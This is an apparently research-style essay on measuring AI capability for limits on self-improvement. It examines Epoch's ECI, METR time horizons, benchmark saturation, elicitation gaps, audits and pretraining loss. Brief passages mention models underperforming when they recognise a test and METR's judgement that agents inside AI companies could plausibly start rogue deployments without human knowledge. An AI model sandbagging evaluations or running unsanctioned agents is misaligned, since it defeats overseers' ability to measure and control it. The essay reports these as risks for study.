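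Changing the scale's zero or unit is harmless by comparison. The equation depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope, so predictions stay the same if a constant is added to all capabilities and difficulties, or if both are doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.7. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A regulator can convert a cap between these conventions, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but can't undo a refit this way. The regulator could freeze the parameters of old benchmarks and estimate only those of new ones, but this would carry old errors forward.

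The ECI formula allows scores to fall from one iteration to the next. In Epoch's table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is about 4 points below the March version, and Claude 2.1 is about 1 point below Claude 2. The interval for the March GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so these declines may not be real. The line in charts of AI progress rises steadily because it includes only models that beat all earlier ones, so it is in effect a running maximum.

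ECI reflects what the benchmarks have in common. Ho and colleagues found that it predicted scores fairly well, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This is a problem for using ECI to limit self-improvement, because a system that is excellent at AI research but poor at most other things could get a low score.

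Separate indices for each field reduce the problem. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone worried about AI systems that write their successors' code would probably care more about the software engineering comparison.

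### Lewis's objection to the distances

In an August 2026 essay that includes the 88% and 27% example, Lewis argues that ECI ranks models, but that the distances between their scores, which a growth limit needs, come from the modelling assumptions.

The logistic curve converts percentages into distances, so that a rise from 27% to 50% counts as the same gain, 1 unit, as a rise from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the first rise would be more than three times the second. The data don't clearly favour either shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two performed about equally well in cross-validation, which tests a fit on data held back from it.

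Lewis considers this a minor problem on its own. ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a model's simple rank, so another reasonable curve would produce much the same overall picture. The benchmarks pose a more serious problem. Their designers aim for tests that separate current and near-future models, so the tests change as the models do. Suppose real progress slows, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability, so that small improvements produce large jumps in score. An analyst who misjudged the benchmarks' slopes would see steady progress. The analyst can detect the narrowing from the fit, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Without that assumption, the data determine capability only up to a monotone transformation, so they fix only the order of the models.

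The unit would have a clearer meaning if the model required every benchmark to have the same slope, because each extra unit of capability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. ECI's slopes differ too much for this to hold. With the two slopes in Epoch's example, 10 extra points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Lewis points out that even with equal slopes, the scale would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and skill at the underlying work might grow faster or slower than those odds.

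Ho and colleagues, who made the index, acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means and that no single number can fully describe a model. Epoch AI nevertheless maintains that the scale is linear, so a 10-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on it. It also maintains that changes in the slope of a trend indicate faster or slower progress.

Ho and colleagues' best evidence is that their results change little when the inputs change. They randomly dropped some of the benchmarks 100 times and refitted the statistical model each time. The best AI models' yearly gain had a median of 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials. Choosing a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference. Capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers advertise than on benchmarks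 developers ignore, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fit uses no information about dates, yet the best AI models' capabilities form a fairly straight line over time.

This is good evidence that ECI is a stable summary of benchmark performance and that its trend doesn't depend on any small set of benchmarks. It doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because all those refits used the logistic curve and drew on the same pool of benchmarks. A linear trend over time isn't independent confirmation either, since nobody knows whether true capability grows linearly. The most defensible way to read an ECI value is as a set of predicted benchmark scores. A cap of 160 then means a particular expected score on each benchmark, whether or not ECI points are equally spaced.

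### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more natural unit, time. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software work. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour is expected to succeed on half of the tasks that take people an hour, though it does not necessarily work for an hour itself.

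In Lewis's notation, the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\alpha(\log h-\log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, this simplifies to $h/(h+t)$. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and on 20% of four-hour tasks. This is ECI's equation again, with $\log h$ as the capability and $\log t$ as the difficulty, except that difficulty comes from timing people instead of from the fit.

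Because capability in this equation is the logarithm of the horizon, equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by equal factors. Ho and colleagues found that their index tracked the logarithm of the horizon closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, and estimated

$$h=\exp(3.69\,C-4.58)$$

in minutes. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, $C$ rises from 1.60 to 2.65, while the horizon given by this formula goes from about 4 minutes to about 3 hours. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year is a straight line on the first scale. On the second it is an exponential curve, multiplying the horizon by about 7.6 every year.

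A growth limit has to use one of the two scales. When Epoch launched ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. For a system with a one-hour horizon, a limit of 5 ECI points per iteration and a limit of one extra hour per iteration both allow a horizon of about two hours after the first iteration. After four iterations, the first limit allows about 16 hours and the second allows 5.

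Lewis doubts that hours are the right unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, the gain between those two versions was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder relative to that person's ability. On tasks taken from their own work, for instance, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people METR hired to set the times. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability. The argument is plausible, but it rests largely on intuitions about how big an advance "feels", and someone who cares about how much human labour a system can replace may reasonably prefer hours.

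The 50% horizon is also not order-preserving, which matters more for a formal limit. Lewis describes an exercise in which the data were edited so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed. Its horizon fell by about 25%, because the extra successes made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A developer under a cap could therefore lower a system's measured horizon by fixing its careless mistakes on easy tasks. If the rule let work resume below the cap, that improvement could end the halt.

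Like ECI, the horizon depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones for Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from about 9 minutes to about 4. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the revision also raised the estimated rate of progress a lot. METR had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months.

### Has progress sped up?

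Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The horizon's growth is measured on a log scale, so a constant doubling time counts as steady progress, and a 40% acceleration would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months.

Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same break, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units. They also tested their detection method on simulated data. It usually detected a true doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They recommend using it to flag possible speed-ups for further study.

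The evidence for acceleration has since become stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and judged them by how well they predicted later data. Three of the measures showed acceleration: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit used separate straight lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the growth rate remained uncertain. The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML alone, showed no acceleration.

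Lewis's rival explanation is that the benchmarks changed. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, at the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. METR's task set similarly switches from very short tasks to longer ones, and its trend bends near that point. If Lewis is right, both scales are distorted in the same way, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The steady trend on WeirdML doesn't settle the question, because Epoch can attribute it to that benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

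Both sides agree that the measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. That makes them a poor guide to general progress. But programming is one of the abilities of most concern for self-improvement, so an acceleration confined to it would still matter.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

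The main measurement behind the estimate was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR thought this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis with a different curve or set of tests.

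Anthropic's safety policy already depends on a number of this kind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the policy that applies when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

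### What survives a change of scale

A ratio of growth rates stays the same if only the scale's zero and unit change. One growth rate is still twice another whether GPT-5's score is written as 2.65 or 150, so in this limited sense Epoch is right that relative changes in slope are meaningful.

Changing the spacing between scores can remove an acceleration without changing any model's rank. Suppose the best score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 160 in the next, so the annual gain doubles. If each point above 140 counts for half as much, the gain is 10 in both years. One could also score each model by the date on which the best available model first reached its level. The best score would then advance by exactly one year per year, even during an intelligence explosion.

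Rescaling the index in a way that keeps the models in order doesn't change the date on which the best model passed a given level. It also leaves some comparisons of speed unchanged. If one developer takes twelve months to get from 140 to 150 and another takes six, the second was twice as fast over that stretch on every such scale. The estimates of acceleration, however, compare a recent climb with an earlier one lower on the scale. Calling the recent climb faster requires assuming that a point near the top represents at least roughly as much capability as a point further down.

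METR's finding is still informative, because it would take a considerable distortion of the scale to make steady progress look like a twofold change. But a law that set a threshold at exactly 2 would need to specify the index, the benchmarks and the curve, since a different choice of any of them could move the estimate across the threshold.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Two models with the same index score may also differ a good deal in what they can do outside the benchmarks. Epoch's staff tested this on tasks they do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and people graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65% each.

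In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported results for six models, including the successors to those two. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were nearly tied on ECI. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings.

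The tasks come from one small organisation, and grading them by hand involves judgement, so the exact gap might not carry over to other workplaces. But much of Epoch's work is AI research, which is closer than most benchmark questions to what a self-improving system would have to do. Under a cap on ECI, the two models would have counted as nearly equal.

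## Can tests show what a system cannot do?

To show that a system complies with a cap, a developer needs an upper estimate of its capability, a number that the true value probably doesn't exceed. Tests mostly supply lower estimates. Solving a problem shows that a system has the ability to do so, but a system that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or the right tools.

### The best result over all methods

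Elicitation covers everything testers do to bring out what a system can do, including prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. Let $m(A,e)$ be the score of system $A$ under elicitation method $e$, and let $E$ be the set of methods that someone might realistically use. Capability can then be defined as

$$K_E(A)=\sup_{e\in E} m(A,e),$$

the lowest number that no method in $E$ exceeds. Adding methods to $E$ can never lower $K_E$, because the best of a larger set is at least as good. This is a fact about the methods and is separate from both senses of "monotone" defined earlier. With $E$ fixed, $K_E$ can still fall from one version of a system to the next.

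The set $E$ needs limits, because every system would get full marks if $E$ included a prompt that contained the answers or an expert who did the work. A usable definition fixes a budget, such as a sum of money for computing and fine-tuning, and excludes expert help. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum covers more methods, so an unchanged model can become more capable under this definition.

Suppose a system scores 35% with the best method a tester has tried. Apart from sampling error, its capability is at least 35%, but it might score 70% after fine-tuning. An upper estimate requires an assumption about the untried methods. If they add at most 15 points, capability is at most 50%. That margin has to come from experience with similar systems, and a better method invented later could exceed it.

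Evidence on the size of this gap is mixed. When METR (2026) revised its time horizons, it changed both its tasks and the software that runs its tests, and it attributed only a small share of the changes in horizons to the software. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, points to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler by February 2026. These jobs would take people weeks or months, and the agents did them better than their measured horizons would suggest, though not perfectly. The jobs had unusually clear specifications, so part of the difference may come from the kind of task rather than from better elicitation.

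A system may also underperform when it recognises a test. Its score is then still a valid lower estimate of its capability, but the gap between them is larger by an unknown amount.

### What a hundred failures prove

Even with the method fixed, repeated failures cannot rule out a small chance of success. If a system succeeds on a task with probability $p$, it fails $n$ independent trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $n=100$, this probability is 5% when $p$ is about 2.95%, so 100 straight failures give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3% on the success rate. For other large $n$, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

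A limit of 3% sounds low, but it offers little protection against a system that can try many times.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 100 test trials | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 10% |

If the true success rate is 0.1%, the tester will probably see no successes, but a system that runs 1,000 agents will probably succeed at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the rate must be below about 0.005%. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 trials without a success. Few testers could run that many trials of a task that takes an agent days.

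These figures assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a system succeeds 10% of the time on one task in a hundred and never on the others, so its average success rate is 0.1%. A thousand attempts at one randomly chosen task have only about a 1% chance of producing a success, because the task is probably one the system never solves, while a thousand attempts at a thousand different tasks still have about a 63% chance. The second case applies to an attacker who will settle for any vulnerable target.

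One success in a thousand attempts is also of little use to someone who can't identify it. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, and a proof checker can pick out a valid proof, so extra attempts are very useful in these cases. Nobody has a similar check for a promising research plan. A cap on a success rate should therefore specify how many attempts the system may make and whether it has a reliable way to select the best.

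### How saturation removes the upper limit

Only failures give an upper limit on what a system can do, so a benchmark that a system passes completely gives only a lower limit. Suppose ten tasks each take a person eight hours, and a model's chance of success on a task of length $t$ is $h/(h+t)$, where $h$ is its horizon. If the model fails all ten, the 95% upper limit on $h$ is about 2.8 hours. If it passes all ten, the lower limit is about 23 hours, and any longer horizon, up to infinity, fits the results at least as well, so the fit can't distinguish a system that can do a day's work from one that can do a year's.

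METR's tasks approached this state early in 2026. In January, METR enlarged its set of tasks by 34%, which lowered the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the gap soon widened again with Opus 4.6, which passed more than 80% of the tasks and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an upper limit of 60 hours. Under a cap of 24 hours, the model would have passed on the central estimate, but the data could not rule out a horizon more than twice the cap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

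Anthropic had the same problem with Opus 4.6. It wanted to rule out that the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but the model had maxed out the tests it had used for this on earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers, who said that the model could not do it. Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers all agreed, the 95% upper limit on the share of their colleagues who disagree would be 17%. The survey also measures only researchers' opinions of the model, which may be wrong.

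By June, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this conclusion on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the tests, and wrote that a more confident one would need more time, tests and information.

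### The November 2026 update

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports results for public models on work related to AI research and presents a combined index, the MCI. Such an index can pool evidence from many tasks, but it can't restore an upper limit on a system's capability if the system passes all of them.

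The length of tasks that AI models can finish has kept growing rapidly where answers can be checked. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, and models would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take ten work weeks by late 2027.

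Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

Results like these come closest to an upper limit, because the models failed. As before, more failed attempts give a tighter limit. If METR's staff had judged 20 independent designs and found none useful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of useful designs would be 14%, and with 100 designs it would be 3%. The limit would apply only to the prompts and tools METR used. Still, designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so failing at it is more relevant to self-improvement than failing most exam questions.

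METR's time horizons also depend on the human times it assigns to tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tests how much. METR's original analysis averages the times of successful human attempts and treats that average as exact. It ignores failed attempts and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a true horizon of 40 hours might be measured as anything from 17 to 92 hours.

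The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. Such an error would therefore affect a limit on the horizon's growth less than a cap on its level. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might also change the doubling time. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would be faster than it looks.

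### The price of harder tasks

Harder tasks can remedy saturation, but they cost more to produce as systems become more capable. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. At \$300 an hour, that costs \$960,000, excluding task design and failed attempts. If each task took ten 40-hour weeks, the cost would be \$12 million. METR has often had to do without such timings, and only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set had measured human times. There is also little time to write new tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, states that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

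Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic model of this process, in which benchmarks wear out as AI improves. A system's score $s$ depends on its true quality $q$, a systematic bias $\xi$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$s=q+\xi+\frac{\epsilon}{B}.$$

Here $B$ is the benchmark's validity. When it halves, the noise doubles. Validity is the sum of what the individual questions contribute,

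$$B=\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j-c)\,(1-z_j),$$

where $c$ is the ability of the best systems. Question $j$ has difficulty $\theta_j$ and weight $\omega_j$, and $z_j$ says how far leaks or targeted training have spoiled it. The function $\phi$ peaks at zero, so a question contributes most when its difficulty matches the best systems' ability.

For three unspoiled questions with difficulties 1, 2 and 3, equal weights of 1 and $\phi(x)=e^{-x^2}$, validity is 1.74 when $c=2$ and 0.39 when $c=4$. The noise is therefore about 4.5 times as large at $c=4$, where the hardest question supplies 95% of the validity. Replacing the worn-out questions means writing new ones near difficulty 4. Esposito and Zhang assume that a question's cost rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few people can write the hardest ones. The timing costs above fit this assumption if difficulty is the logarithm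 of task length, since each equal step in difficulty then multiplies the cost.

The model also implies that companies will spend too little on good benchmarks, because a benchmark's maker captures only a fraction $\alpha$ of its value to society. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the maker stops spending when another dollar would still produce five dollars of public benefit. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend public funding, independent oversight, open procedures, and a secret, continually renewed stock of questions.

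Their definition of validity suits leaderboards better than limits. A question that every system fails adds almost nothing to $B$, because it doesn't help to rank them. For a cap, such questions are the most valuable in the test, because failures give the upper limit. The noise term has a related weakness, because it grows equally in both directions as a benchmark saturates, whereas saturation mainly destroys the upper limit and leaves the lower one intact. A tester who wants to enforce a cap should keep a reserve of tasks well beyond the best systems' reach, even though those tasks won't help to rank systems for some time.

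### Substitutes for benchmarks

Unsolved problems could serve as a reserve of test questions. Testers don't have to pay experts to answer them in advance, and in mathematics a proof checker can often verify a solution. Solving one gives a strong lower estimate of a system's capability, but failing gives only a weak upper estimate, because human researchers have failed too and a system could replace a whole research staff without solving a particular famous problem. Each problem can also be used only once, since the solution may appear in later models' training data. Testers can avoid this limitation by giving a new batch of problems to several versions of a system at the same time.

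Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people work. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025, and it began a larger experiment that August. METR (2026) reports that the new results were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. It also reports that others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, and that some ran several agents at once, which made the time per task hard to interpret. The first two problems make the measured speed-up too low, and an upper limit on capability must not be an underestimate.

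In a newer design, every participant works with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because this result compares two versions, it could inform a growth limit if it held up on other tasks. It doesn't set an upper bound on what either model can do, and people working with a model may hold it back as well as help it.

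Expert surveys and forecasts can give an upper estimate directly, because researchers can ask experts what a system cannot do. The estimate is limited by what the experts know, and employees answering about their own company have an interest in the result. Forecasters can also extrapolate from past progress. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed no break in the trend when it assessed the risk from further development over the following six months. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary progress but least safe for a system that has begun to speed up its own improvement, which is the case a limit on self-improvement is meant to cover.

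Auditors with inside access can combine all these kinds of evidence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR (2026) wrote that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, though METR was uncertain about this.

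Inside access helps with elicitation too. A developer's own staff have strong reasons to get the most out of a model, and auditors can see what those staff have achieved with it. If a company had a model that could do all its research, its computing use and staffing would presumably start to reflect that. But this evidence arrives late, because staff need time to learn what a new model can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes an assessment with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

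An auditor's bound is a judgement such as "unlikely", which outsiders have limited means of checking. In the eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A regulator could still make a halt depend on an auditor's verdict, much as banking supervisors rely on examiners' judgement, but would have to decide in advance how confident the auditor must be.

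Audits also have to keep up with new versions of the systems. METR published its summaries on Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on June 9, September 1 and November 9, at intervals of twelve and ten weeks. At that pace, an audit as thorough as the eleven-week one would finish about when the next version arrived.

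## Could pretraining loss or training compute serve as the measure?

An audit that finishes when the next version arrives is too slow to enforce a limit on its own. Pretraining loss and training compute are available sooner. Developers routinely record pretraining loss, which measures how well a new model predicts text, and they can count the computing operations used to train it. Neither measure requires anyone to write harder tasks each year.

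### From prediction to loss

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs, and other methods to train the model to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss describes the model only as it was before post-training.

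Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

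Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, and $e^L$ is the perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, $L$, is 0.77, so the perplexity is 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely options.

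Lower loss is better, so a cap on capability becomes a minimum allowed loss. A program can store a token of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the loss also gives the size of a compressed file, and a better predictor produces a smaller one. A loss of 0.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is about 1.1 bits per token.

### OpenAI's curve and the "common limits"

In the essay of 22 November 2026 that proposed a limit based on loss, Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly use intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge corpus. If new abilities emerge mainly through better compression, a measure based on perplexity should work whether people or AI systems do the development, so it would suit a self-improving system.

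Earlier research offers some support for using pretraining loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed similarly on other tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. But those models shared a training corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and a self-improving system might change all three.

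The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists Pachocki's other reasons. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before RL, when they may start to create dangerous behaviour.

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

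Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, but the range comes from extrapolating recent progress, and there is no theoretical reason to expect anything special there. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore restrict an unknown set of abilities.

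Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first limit's value or its milestone.

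### Has the fall in loss sped up sevenfold?

METR staff soon fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the unreleased model, which had a loss of 0.732. Starting from that loss, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, or about seventeen months at the old one.

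The exact ratio is uncertain, and what it means for capability is even less certain. 机器之心 reports that METR estimates the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times, and that ECI, Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, did not accelerate as much. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on the index, and the sevenfold figure doesn't mean that capability accelerated sevenfold.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The loss is an average over tokens, so a smaller test set makes it noisier. If the surprise per token has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and tokens are independent, the standard error is 0.015 with 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 with a million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, which makes the true error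 larger, but every model is tested on the same code, so part of the error cancels when two models are compared. Sampling noise could make the date of the bend uncertain, but it is unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1.

Systematic errors could matter more. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which tends to raise the loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, the early decline was steeper than it looks and the later acceleration smaller. The training data could also have included copies or later versions of the test files, which would lower the loss of recent models without making them better at anything else.

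Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provide a partial check. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a fall of about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Anthropic's best internal model in November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast. Choosing different models as endpoints would change this ratio, but it suggests that Anthropic's progress has sped up much less than the OpenAI curve would predict.

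### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But using it as a limit is a problem because it does not account for RL. Kaplan compared losses with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. The table lists the pairs of losses and AECI scores reported by 机器之心, next to the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Losses for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not comparable because each company uses its own code and units.

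| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

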